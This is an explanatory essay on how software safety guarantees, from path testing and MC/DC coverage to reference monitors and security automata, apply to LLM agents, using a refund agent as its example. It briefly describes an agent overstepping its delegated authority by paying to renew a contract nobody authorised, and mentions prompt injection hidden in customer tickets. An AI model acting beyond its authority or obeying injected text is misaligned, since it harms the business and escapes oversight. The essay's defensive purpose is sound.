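# Transferring software safety guarantees to systems whose execution paths are chosen at runtime

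## What the guarantees of conventional software rest on

A software safety guarantee is a claim about every run of a program, such as that a payment system never pays the same invoice twice or that an infusion pump never exceeds the dose a nurse has set. Engineers have spent more than fifty years developing ways to justify such claims, and many of their methods only work if someone wrote down the program's steps before it ran. This isn't true of AI agents, in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) chooses the next action while the task is running. Businesses now connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases and payment systems, so it matters which of the old guarantees still hold for them and which have to be justified in a new way.

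An *execution path* is the sequence of steps that a program or agent takes in one run. *Control flow* is whatever determines which step comes next. In conventional software, a programmer writes the control flow into the source code as branches and loops, whereas in an agent the model chooses most of the steps, based on all the text it has received so far.

### The same refund job, done by a program and by an agent

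For example, a shop's customers request refunds through a web form, which produces a ticket. A conventional program reads the ticket, looks up the account and compares the two to verify that the request comes from the account holder. It then checks whether the request meets the shop's refund terms and whether the amount exceeds 200 euros, in which case a member of staff has to approve it. Apart from crashes and network failures, the program has five paths.

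| Path | After the program has read the ticket and looked up the account |
|---|---|
| 1 | The identity check fails; an email asks for proof of identity |
| 2 | Identity is fine but the terms rule out a refund; an email refuses |
| 3 | The terms allow a refund of 200 euros or less; the program pays and emails a confirmation |
| 4 | The terms allow a refund above 200 euros but the staff member declines; an email refuses |
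| 5 | The terms allow a refund above 200 euros and the staff member approves; the program pays and emails a confirmation |

Every request the shop receives will follow one of these five rows. A customer can affect which row a request follows by typing a different order number or amount, but cannot add a sixth row unless the software has a bug.

The agent has the same job and five tools: read ticket, look up account, request approval, issue refund and send email. A request by the model to use a tool is a *tool call*, and the ordinary code around the model that carries out these calls is the *harness*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and model interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message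 for the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which may take hundreds of calls.

The harness of a refund agent need not contain a rule such as "if the amount exceeds 200 euros, request approval". The shop can put that rule in the prompt instead, which makes the model more likely to request approval but doesn't prevent it from issuing the refund without approval. The prompt also contains the customer's ticket, so the customer's words can influence which step the model picks next and lead it to sequences of steps that nobody at the shop had thought of.

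The shop accepts this because real complaints are messy. Half the parcel may have arrived, the order may have been a gift, or the customer may have two accounts. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. It recommends agents for open-ended problems where developers cannot predict the number of steps or hardcode a fixed path, and it describes customer support, including refunds, as a natural fit.

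The drawback is that nobody knows the path beforehand. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define an agent's execution path as a series of discrete steps, each with an action type, an input and an output. They point out that the same agent may take different paths on different runs of the same task, and they report lengths from a handful of steps to thousands. Given one ticket about a broken kettle, the refund agent might look up the account, email the customer a question, request approval and then pay on one run, but pay first on the next.

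The difference between conventional programs and agents is clearest in cases nobody planned for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an employee, a conventional program and an agent are each processing invoices when a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The employee recognises that a renewal is a new commitment and escalates. The program stops because the renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription helps with the invoices and attempt the payment, although signing a contract has legal consequences and nobody delegated that authority to it. The conventional program needs no rule against renewing the subscription because nobody has written a path that would let it do so.

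### Five rules for the refund desk

The shop wants the following to hold, whichever version it runs:

- R1: No refund above 200 euros goes out without approval by someone other than the requester.
- R2: Identity verification comes before any disclosure of account data and before any refund.
- R3: One customer's data never reaches another person.
- R4: Every ticket eventually gets an answer.
- R5: Each refund is one that the refund terms allow.

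None of the five tools verifies identity. The conventional program does this with a comparison in code, but in the agent as it stands, the comparison happens only if the model makes it. R5 depends on how one reads the refund terms, which takes judgement in awkward cases. R4 differs because a ticket that has waited a month might still be answered tomorrow, which affects what anyone can check while the agent is running.

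### Evidence about paths

Knowing the paths is one way to support rules like these. People list the paths, test them and review the code that produces them. NIST (1996), the US standards institute, described one such method, structured testing, which uses the control flow of the source code to determine which paths to test. The refund program needs only five tests, one for each row, plus a few around the boundary at exactly 200 euros.

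Larger programs have too many paths to test them all. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions in a row give 2^25, or about 33.5 million, possible paths, and a loop without a fixed bound gives infinitely many. Testers therefore run a selection and use coverage criteria to judge whether it is good enough. The refund agent can produce 5^10, or about 9.8 million, different sequences of ten tool calls, counting only the names of the tools and ignoring the contents of the emails. Conventional programs can have as many paths, so the number of paths cannot be what distinguishes agents.

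The larger difference seems to be in reviewing. Someone reading the refund program can find the only two places where the code issues a refund. One is behind the test that the amount is 200 euros or less, and the other is behind the approval branch. If that branch also compares the approver with the requester, the reader knows that R1 holds on every path, including for combinations of inputs that no tester tried. In the agent, a single function in the harness issues refunds, and the loop can reach it at any moment. The conditions under which it does so depend on the model's numerical parameters, and nobody can read branches from those as they can from source code. The shop can still test the agent, but a passed test records a path that the model took once, on one ticket, and the same ticket may lead to a different path next time.

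Long before agents existed, security engineers distrusted guarantees that rested on testing alone. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) discussed "tiger teams", groups that test a system by trying to break into it. No known team had failed by then, but Anderson argued that if one did, the system's security would still be unknown, because the result depends on who was on the team, and fixing the flaws a team finds does not ensure that no others remain.

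### Limits that hold on every path

The Air Force, like the refund desk, could not list in advance every path a program might take. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs, so it had to guard against programs that hostile users had not yet written. Anderson's panel therefore looked for protection that did not require knowing the program, and settled on the *reference monitor*, a component outside the program that checks every protected action before it happens.

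In the 1972 version, the monitor works from a table. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a program, and each column for an object, such as a file or a device. The cell where they meet records whether the subject may read, write to, or execute the object. The monitor allows any request that matches the cell, regardless of what the program did before or will do next. The written rules by which a monitor allows or refuses an action are now called a *policy*.

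Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking, and gave a reason for each:

- It must be tamper proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that runs with the check suspended becomes part of the security apparatus, and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and nobody has grounds for certifying the system.

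These requirements ruled out the commercial systems of the day. The report's example was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a monitor of sorts. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, which violated the second requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would violate the third, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

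The size requirement matters for agents because a monitor frees people from having to know the paths of the program it watches only if they know the monitor's own paths. They can list and review those paths because the monitor is small. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, builds on this idea. It treats the model as an untrusted component and makes no assumptions about its behavior. The *trusted computing base*, meaning the parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, then includes the monitor, the policy and the underlying operating system, but not the model.

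In 1975, three years after the Air Force report, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed design principles that security engineers still quote. One of them, *complete mediation*, generalizes the monitor's second requirement: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and suspicion of any shortcut in which the system reuses the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed in the meantime.

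Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege* asks that every program and every user operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The aim is mainly to limit the damage from bugs, accidents and attacks. For example, a component that cannot issue refunds cannot issue a wrong one. The principle also means that when somebody misuses a permission, there are fewer programs to investigate. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves another look, but the violation may turn out not to matter.

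Least privilege does not help when the job itself requires the dangerous action, such as paying refunds. For such cases, businesses have long used *separation of duties*, which requires different parties to propose, approve and carry out a sensitive action. The computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson brought it into computer security in 1987, in a paper that contrasted commercial practice with the military concern for secrecy. In their purchasing example, one person authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, another records the invoice and another authorises payment. An employee who controlled all four steps could pay a fictitious supplier for nonexistent goods and still make the books balance. When different people handle the steps, the records are more likely to match what happened in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson's basic rule was that a person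 who may create or certify a type of transaction may not also execute it. They acknowledged that the arrangement fails if employees collude. The assumption that they will not collude needs to be re-examined where the proposer and the approver might be two copies of one model.

### What the limits took for granted

Only some of this carries over to agents unchanged, even though none of it depends on the execution path. For example, a payment service that rejects any refund above 200 euros without a valid approval on file will do so whether the request comes from a program, an agent or an employee.

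But a limit that ignores the path also ignores what happened earlier on it. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent with permission to read a database and permission to send email. It needs both for its work, but together they are enough to leak the database. Conventional access control, at least in most implementations, cannot distinguish the harmless combination from the harmful one. The refund desk has this problem with R3. It may look up accounts and send emails, and whether it breaches R3 depends on whose data goes into which message. The conventional program's permissions were just as broad, but R3 held because the programmer had written an email template that drew on only one account, and a reviewer could check that it did.

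Least privilege also depends on someone knowing beforehand what a program will do, so that they can grant only the permissions it needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the example of Android, where an app generally performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can choose the permissions in advance and the user can consider them at installation. An agent receives its task in everyday language, and the task can change during the conversation. The refund desk is an easier case than most because five tools cover everything it does, but even there, the agent doesn't need to be able to make payments when a ticket asks only about opening hours.

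Anderson assumed that every user is positively identified at all times, but the monitor concept does not cover how to achieve this. A monitor that correctly checks what the account holder may do is of little use for R2 if someone else is writing in.

The old refund program satisfied its rules through a mixture of these supports, and as long as it ran, nobody needed to know which support each rule depended on. R1 might have held because a reviewer saw that the approval branch came before the payment. It might also have held because the payment service refused large refunds without an approval, in which case R1 didn't need the branch. Both versions of the program would have passed the same tests. If an agent replaces the program, R1 is still guaranteed only in the second case. Anyone making that replacement therefore has to check whether each rule, from R1 to R5, depended on knowing the path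 or on a limit that holds whatever the path.

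## Finding which paths can still be listed, tested and reviewed

A shop that replaces its refund program with an agent loses evidence that relied on knowing the program's paths. How much it loses depends on what that evidence showed. Aviation is a useful example because regulators want to see such evidence before they approve an aircraft's software. Developers mostly get this approval by following the DO-178C standard, which succeeded the similar DO-178B in 2011.

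### Looking for code that nobody asked for

*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (Sun, Brain and colleagues, 2017) describes two steps. Testers first write tests from the requirements alone and check that these tests cover every requirement adequately. They then run the tests and record which parts of the code ran, a step called *structural coverage analysis*.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide to the older standard, warns against writing tests from the code rather than from the requirements. Testers who work from the code tend to accept whatever it does as correct, and they cannot notice a requirement that nobody implemented.

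Suppose a programmer once added a branch to the refund program that skips approval for the shop's own employees, and told nobody. No requirement mentions the branch, so tests written from the requirements will probably miss it, and the coverage report will list it as code that never ran. Somebody then has to explain it. Rapita Systems, a vendor of coverage tools, gives four possible explanations:

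- The code does something necessary that no requirement mentions, so the developers add the requirement and its tests.
- A requirement exists but nobody wrote the test, so they write it.
- The code serves no purpose, so they remove it.
- The code is meant for another configuration of the product, so they show that such a configuration exists.

The secret branch for employees would have to become an official rule or be removed. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce an official clarification that describes the benefit modestly, as "a greater level of confidence that there are no unintended functions". *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (Zaeske, Albini and colleagues, 2024) also cautions that tests can reveal errors but cannot prove that none remain.

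Testing against detailed requirements also takes a long time. Sun and colleagues put the average at two days per function, which comes to 20,000 working days for a program of 250,000 lines with 25 lines to a function.

### Four tests for one refund decision

The standard requires more coverage for software whose failure could do more harm. Statement coverage means the tests ran every statement at least once. Decision coverage means every decision also came out both true and false. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC.

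A *condition* is a true-or-false expression with no AND or OR inside it, and a *decision* is the whole expression that conditions make up. To reach MC/DC, the tests must use every entry and exit point of the program and make every condition and every decision come out both true and false. They must also show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision while the other conditions stay the same.

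Leaving the refund terms aside, the refund program pays if *(small amount OR approved) AND verified*. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, and testing four of those combinations is enough for MC/DC.

| Small amount | Approved | Verified | Pay? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| yes | yes | no | no | |
| yes | no | yes | yes | T1 |
| yes | no | no | no | T2 |
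| no | yes | yes | yes | T3 |
| no | yes | no | no | |
| no | no | yes | no | T4 |
| no | no | no | no | |

T1 and T4 differ only in the amount, T3 and T4 only in the approval, and T1 and T2 only in the verification, and the outcome changes within each pair. Three tests would not be enough, because they form only three pairs, and each pair would have to differ in exactly one condition, with a different condition for each pair. But if the first and second tests differ in one condition, and the second and third in another, then the first and third differ in two.

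Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions that each appear once (Lee and Nam, 2025, *EQ-Robin*). Testing every combination requires 2^*n*. Hayhurst and colleagues report that five airborne systems from 1995 contained two decisions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, whereas MC/DC can be achieved with 37 tests.

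The four tests do not catch every mistake. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes *small amount OR (approved AND verified)*. The program then pays small refunds to people whose identity it has not verified, which breaches R2. T2 catches this mistake, but a tester could have replaced T2 with the combination no, yes, no, which also forms a pair with T3 for the verification. That set still satisfies MC/DC, and the faulty program passes all four of its tests. Any set of four tests leaves four of the eight combinations untried, so 16 different decisions would pass it.

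The tests that MC/DC requires also depend on how the programmer lays out the code. Hayhurst and colleagues show this by splitting an expression of the same form into two lines, which here would be *allowed = small amount OR approved* and *pay = allowed AND verified*. Three tests then satisfy MC/DC for each line separately: T1, T4, and a large approved refund for an unverified customer. None of them covers a large approved refund for a verified customer, which is the case approval exists for.

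The condition "small amount" is itself a comparison with 200 euros. Tests with refunds of 10 and 5,000 euros satisfy MC/DC, and would still satisfy it if the programmer had mistyped 200 as 2,000. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore recommend testing amounts just below, at and just above the limit.

Some combinations cannot occur. If the program rejects unverified customers before it reaches this decision, T2 never happens in a complete run, and no other pair can show the effect of verification. Testers would have to call the function directly to run T2. Lee and Nam give an example with five conditions in which one impossible test leaves a condition without a pair. Their tool then rearranges the expression into an equivalent one and looks for another minimal set.

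Engineers disagree about whether the coverage requirement is worth the money. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) summarises a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which more than 75% of respondents found the requirement difficult and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. The same paper cites a case study in which the additional tests uncovered important errors. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found that coverage is not strongly correlated with a test suite's effectiveness once they controlled for the number of tests. Coverage therefore seems most useful for finding code that the tests never reached, while a high percentage is weaker evidence that the code is correct.

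### What a code review certifies

DO-178C also requires people to review the source code. According to Sun and colleagues, the reviewers check that the code complies with the detailed requirements and the software architecture, follows the coding standards, and is verifiable, accurate and consistent. They also check that each part traces back to a requirement.

All of these are claims about a text. They apply to future runs because the computer executes that text, provided the compiler has translated it faithfully. A reviewer who notices the misplaced bracket doesn't need the right four tests. The approval applies only to the version the reviewer read, so if the decision changes, someone has to read it again. A shop has a similar duty when its provider updates the model, though it has less to read.

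### Programs that loaded code while running

Reviewers didn't always have the complete text of a conventional program, and even when they did, testers only sampled its paths. To cover a loop, one test has to enter it and one has to leave it. But a loop that works on the first pass may still fail on the thousandth, when memory is full.

Some programs also choose part of their code at runtime. With *reflection*, a program builds a function's name as text and then calls the function by that name. Plug-ins add code that the original developers have never seen, and many languages have a command that runs any text as code. Static analysis tools, which examine source code without running it, cannot determine what such programs will call, but engineers have found several ways to work around this.

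One approach was to have developers list the code that a program might reach. GraalVM Native Image, a compiler that needs all of a Java program's code in advance, has developers declare what the program will reach through reflection when the compiler cannot work it out. Another approach was to check code when it is loaded. The Linux kernel lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, while it is running. Before the kernel runs one, a verifier traces the program's possible paths and rejects the program if it cannot finish checking it within a fixed limit. The paths are therefore listed after the kernel is released instead of before, which works because the kernel only accepts programs simple enough to check this way.

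Web browsers are a harder case because an ordinary page loads scripts from several companies whenever someone opens it, and those scripts can change overnight. With a *Content Security Policy*, a website sends the browser a list of the sources from which the page may load scripts. An online shop could list its own server and its payment provider. If an attacker hides a script in a product review, the browser blocks it. Unless the site makes an exception, the policy also blocks commands that run text as code. The site can add a fingerprint of a reviewed script file, so that the browser rejects the file if even one character has changed since the review. However, the list of sources doesn't limit what an approved script does.

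Agents have these problems too. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects. In 123 of them, plug-ins, scripts or configured tools could run code from outside the fixed application. The remedies look familiar. Of those 123, 93 registered their extensions in an explicit list, 89 had a way to isolate the code from the rest of the computer, and 87 had rules about what the code could do.

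These remedies suit plug-ins, because a plug-in is a file that somebody can list, fingerprint or inspect before it runs. They help less with the model itself. A shop that hosts its own model can fingerprint the parameter file to confirm that the model hasn't changed since last week, but nobody can search that file for a branch that pays refunds too early. Still, a harness can refuse a tool call that nobody predicted, just as a browser can refuse a script that nobody predicted.

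### Counting the agent's paths

The refund agent's five tools allow about 9.8 million orders of exactly ten calls. If the harness ends a run after ten calls but also allows shorter runs, the total is

5 + 5² + 5³ + … + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,030.

Trying each order once would take 23 years at a minute per run. A refund of up to 200 euros can have 20,000 different amounts in whole cents, and if each amount counts as a separate action, there are about 10⁴³ orders of exactly ten calls. Testers also can't work through such a list with the model running, because the model picks the order. They can replace the model with a script that plays back any order, but that tests only the harness.

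In 6,059,229 of the 12,207,030 orders, the agent issues a refund before it has requested any approval. Swapping the two tools turns each of these orders into one where the approval request comes first, and only 88,572 orders contain neither tool, so the count is just under half the total. If the refund is above 200 euros, all of these orders breach R1. Some of the others do too, because the agent may issue the refund after a staff member has declined the request.

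But all these orders have to pass through the single function that issues refunds. A check there for a valid approval would stop them all, and a handful of tests could cover it. So it makes sense to start with the dangerous actions and work backwards, rather than start with the paths.

### Full coverage of the harness, one order tried

A simple harness consists of a loop, a branch for each of the five tools and a branch for the final message. One scripted run that calls each tool once and ends with a message executes every branch. Branch coverage is then 100%, although the testers have tried only one order out of 12,207,030.

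Measuring coverage of the code that runs the model doesn't help either. That code performs largely the same multiplications and additions on different numbers for every prompt, so a single reply on any topic executes nearly all of it. The conditions for paying a refund are in the model's parameters, or *weights*, which have no branches for a coverage tool to mark.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much an agent's path varies between runs of the same task. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each performed the same 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same results. Five of the models called the tools in an average of 1.6 to 2.2 different orders per task, and the sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 3.3. The contents of the calls varied more than their order. Yagubyan found that this variation did not predict failure, but much of it was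 harmless, such as writing "alice" for "Alice", whereas a change in the amount of a refund would not be.

A model can behave consistently and still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models, which averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions on identical inputs. On the hard tasks, models behaved consistently in 61 cases and gave the wrong answer in 52 of them. Newer models may well vary less than the ones in these two studies.

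Covering the harness with tests is still worthwhile, because it has ordinary bugs and decides what happens to the model's output. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the developers of ten widely used agents test their own code. On average, the tests ran 49% of the lines and 37% of the branches. They ran only 44% of the lines in code whose behavior depends on what the model returns, such as the code that reads a tool call and picks the function to run. This code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches.

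The researchers also planted artificial faults in this code, and the existing tests detected 34% of them on average. The tests for Kimi Code, the best-tested agent, ran 93% of the lines but detected 71% of the faults, which is another reason not to treat coverage as a measure of correctness. Using their own test generator, the researchers found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

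Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 branch conditions and sorted them by purpose. Tests had covered every outcome for 15 of the 30 conditions that enforce a policy, but for only 14 of the 98 that coordinate the agent's steps. The likely reason is that a tester can easily make a policy check pass or fail, whereas the coordinating code depends on everything that has happened in the run so far. The sample contained few policy checks, but they seem to be the easiest part of an agent to test properly, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to move guarantees out of the model.

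### Sorting the components

The following procedure separates what people can list, test and review from what they can only try out.

1. Write down every action that could break one of the rules. For the refund desk these are looking up an account, issuing a refund and sending an email. For R4, which requires an answer to every ticket, it is the lack of an action that matters.
2. For each action, find all the code that can trigger it, and whatever decides whether that code runs. Include side entrances, such as a maintenance script that also issues refunds.
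3. Check whether each component on the way has a fixed text that determines its response to every input. If it does, test it from the requirements, measure the structural coverage and have someone review it.
4. If a component has a text but the model interprets it, as with a prompt, have someone read it for errors and contradictions. Don't count its sentences as branches.
5. Treat whatever remains as the model's choice, and sample it.
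6. Note what can change after release, such as plug-ins, remote tools and the model itself. Either freeze the version or treat the component as unreviewed.

The result for the refund desk looks like this:

| Component | What people can do before release | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The five tools | Test, measure coverage, review | When the model calls them, and with what arguments |
| Harness | Test, measure coverage, review | The order of the calls |
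| Policy and monitor | Test every decision to MC/DC, review in full | Whether the policy expresses what the shop wants |
| Prompt, including the refund terms | Read and correct | Whether the model follows it |
| The model's choices | Sample by running tickets | All the tickets and orders that nobody tried |

A reviewer can certify that a prompt's instructions are present and make sense, but not that the agent will obey them, so obedience belongs in the last row of the table. This limit is easy to miss because a prompt can read like a program. For example, "Request approval for any refund above 200 euros" reads like the branch it replaces, and a reviewer can usefully point out that another paragraph sets the limit at 250.

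A small change would move part of R2 from the bottom row to the top. R2 depends on comparing the ticket with the account, which the model currently does. The shop could instead build this check into the look-up tool, so that the tool returns nothing until the details match. R5 is harder to move, since applying the refund terms to a half-delivered parcel takes judgement. The shop could also have the agent commit to a plan before it starts, which would make the order of the steps reviewable too, though the agent would be somewhat less flexible.

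### Substitutes for path coverage

Testers who rely on sampling must decide when to stop. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. Development teams use their own rules, such as checking a sample of recorded runs or setting an acceptable failure rate. Several researchers have therefore tried to define something like coverage for agents.

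*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a set of such measures. The simplest is the share of the agent's tools that the tests have used, so one run that calls each tool once scores 100%. A stricter measure could be the share of possible pairs of consecutive calls that the tests have included. Five tools give 25 ordered pairs, and a run of ten calls contains nine pairs, so three suitable runs could include them all.

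Checking pairs of tools would catch more than checking single tools, but it would miss what the refund rules depend on. An approval request followed by a refund counts as the same pair whether the staff member agreed or declined, and whether or not the refund went to the customer in question. Checking pairs would also miss violations that span distant steps, such as the agent looking up one customer's account at step two and putting the data into another customer's email at step nine.

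Pairs that never turn up are also hard to explain. When tests leave a branch of a conventional program uncovered, someone can read the code to decide which of Rapita Systems' four explanations applies. When the refund agent never issues a refund directly after reading the ticket, there is no code to read. The model might never do this for any ticket, or a ticket that triggers it might not have arrived yet.

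*AgentAssay* also estimates what share of all possible paths the tests have seen. Since nobody can list those paths, it borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed:

estimated total = *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *d* is the number of different paths observed, *f*₁ the number observed exactly once and *f*₂ the number observed exactly twice. Suppose 200 test tickets produce 12 different paths, four of them seen once and two seen twice. The estimated total is 12 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 16 paths, so coverage is 12/16, or 75%. If the next ticket produces a new path, *d* rises to 13 and *f*₁ to 5. The estimated total rises to 19.25 and coverage falls to 68%, although the testers know more than before. *AgentAssay* acknowledges such temporary drops.

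A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes future tickets will resemble the test tickets. The estimate therefore doesn't cover complaints worded to trick the agent. Even with ordinary tickets, a path that occurs once in a million runs will hardly affect the estimate.

An agent's state is the point it has reached together with what it has seen so far. *AgentAssay* groups similar states and calculates state coverage as 1 − e^(−*s*/*λ*), where *s* is the number of groups observed and *λ* is the number expected for that type of agent. With *λ* = 50, observing 50 groups gives 63% and observing 150 gives 95%. The percentage rises as the tests find new groups, but it doesn't measure how much is left to test, because no list of all states exists. It also depends on how the states are grouped. If the grouping ignores whose address is on an email, the tests can score highly without ever checking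 R3.

*AgentAssay* argues that higher coverage leads testers to find more faults, under certain assumptions about how the faults are distributed. This claim calls for caution, because Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the link was weak even for ordinary code. Coverage measures still help testers notice what they have neglected, such as a tool that no test has called. Testers can separately estimate how often the agent fails by running it repeatedly.

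Avionics testers start from written requirements, a step that all these measures also lack. A coverage report exposes unintended code only because someone has written down what the code is intended to do. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found that the largest share of contributions concerned testing and the smallest concerned requirements. Without requirements, a tester who sees the agent take a new path has no basis for calling it wrong.

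### What 157 open-source projects test

The study by Dai and colleagues gives an idea of current practice. In May 2026, they searched GitHub, a website where developers publish code. From 5,852 raw search hits, they selected 157 projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. Each project had to connect to a language model, contain something people could run, and let the model act, for example by running commands or editing files. Reviewers then read the documentation, code, settings and tests, and recorded where each agent could act, which safeguards it had, what its developers tested and how a dangerous action might happen. Every entry had to cite something in the project's files.

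They found conventional tests in 137 projects (87%), tests related to security or safety in 95 (61%), and evaluations of the agent's behavior, such as benchmarks or simulated attacks, in 78 (50%). Only 8 (5%) had tests for *prompt injection* or similar attacks, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page, a file or, at the refund desk, a customer's ticket.

Developers mostly test the parts that behave like conventional software. They have also built many safeguards, but not always on every route an agent can take. In 152 projects, the agent could reach similar capabilities by more than one route, so a check on one might not cover another. For example, a refund system might require approval for large refunds made through a web form but not for those made through a staff chat command.

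The figures show only that a project contains a certain kind of test or safeguard, and Dai and colleagues stress that they did not measure whether it works. The categories changed during the analysis, and the researchers did not calculate how often reviewers agreed. Coding and browser agents are overrepresented, and companies may run attack tests that they do not publish. Even so, there would have to be a great many unpublished tests for 8 out of 157 to be reassuring.

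Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each check to the action it protects, so that it applies on every route, and giving every powerful route a test that fails when someone removes the check. The shop can find out whether R1 has such a test by deleting the approval check from the payment service in a test environment and running all the tests. If they still pass, none of them tests R1.

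## Stating each guarantee so that it can be checked during a run

A test that fails when someone deletes the approval check shows that the check exists, but not that it enforces what the shop means by R1. Showing that requires turning R1 into a condition that ordinary code can evaluate while the agent is running. Some rules can't be put in that form, however carefully the shop words them, and researchers had largely worked out which ones long before there were agents.

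### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far and the next step, not about what the program will do later or would have done with different input.

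Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce nothing beyond *safety properties*, which are rules whose every breach shows up in the steps taken so far. The argument goes like this:

- The monitor judges one run at a time, so each run must obey or break the rule on its own, without comparison with other runs. Schneider calls a rule of this kind a *property*.
- The program may stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a forbidden sequence pass in the hope that later steps will put it right. Once a run has broken the rule, every continuation of it has to count as a breach too.
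- The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so each breach has to happen at some definite step.

P(σ) means that run σ, which may be finite or endless, obeys the rule. P is a safety property if every run σ that breaks the rule has a finite beginning σ′ such that every run starting with σ′ also breaks it. For R1, σ′ might end with a payment of 250 euros that nobody had approved, and approving it five minutes later would not undo the violation.

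A *liveness property*, such as R4, requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite run can be continued in at least one way that obeys the rule, so no finite run can show a breach.

The monitor checks only the run that occurs, so it needs no list of possible paths and works the same way whether the program has five possible runs or 12,207,030. A safety property can therefore still hold when a model takes over the control flow, provided that the monitor checks every relevant action. Ensuring that it does is a separate engineering task.

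However, this kind of enforcement only prevents actions. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service, so a seller who does nothing at all obeys the rule. Similarly, an agent that never pays anyone satisfies R1 and R2.

### R2 as a security automaton

Schneider describes safety properties with *security automata*. A security automaton has states, including at least one starting state, and a transition function that takes the current state and a step and gives the next state. If the function gives no next state, the monitor halts the program before the step happens. Schneider's example forbids sending messages after reading a file, and needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read".

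R2 also needs two states, but here a step unlocks actions instead of locking them.

| State | Identity check passes | Disclose account data | Issue refund | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified (start) | Go to Verified | No transition: halt | No transition: halt | Stay |
| Verified | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |

Each account needs its own copy of the automaton, because one customer's identity check must not unlock another customer's account. In practice, the monitor would keep a list of the accounts verified in this run.

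This takes only a few lines of code. Connecting the column headings to real events is harder. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The same applies to R2:

- "Identity check passes" should be an event that code produces, such as a successful comparison inside the look-up tool. If the model reports the event instead, the automaton only ensures that the model claimed to have checked.
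- "Disclose account data" is not one of the five tools. The agent discloses data by email, but the payment service might also send an automatic receipt with the customer's home address on it.
- "Issue refund" has to include vouchers and store credit if the shop ever adds a tool for them.

Code cannot easily tell whether an email contains account data, so the shop could treat every email as a disclosure, except for a fixed message that asks for proof of identity. That rule is stricter than R2, but Schneider's theory allows the substitution because a monitor that blocks everything R2 forbids enforces R2, even if it blocks other actions too. Stricter rules can block harmless actions, and a rule that forbade every action would be enforceable but useless. This one would block a reply about opening hours to someone who hasn't proved who they are.

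Automata also combine easily. If the shop runs one for R1 and one for R2 side by side, a step goes ahead only if both allow it. The shop can therefore write, test and replace each rule separately.

### Monitors that edit, and events that no monitor can stop

Halting the program is a crude response to a violation. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that a monitor that can only halt the program enforces exactly those safety properties that a program satisfies before it has done anything and for which an algorithm can decide whether a finite run complies. The paper also analyses *edit automata*, which can suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf as well as halt it.

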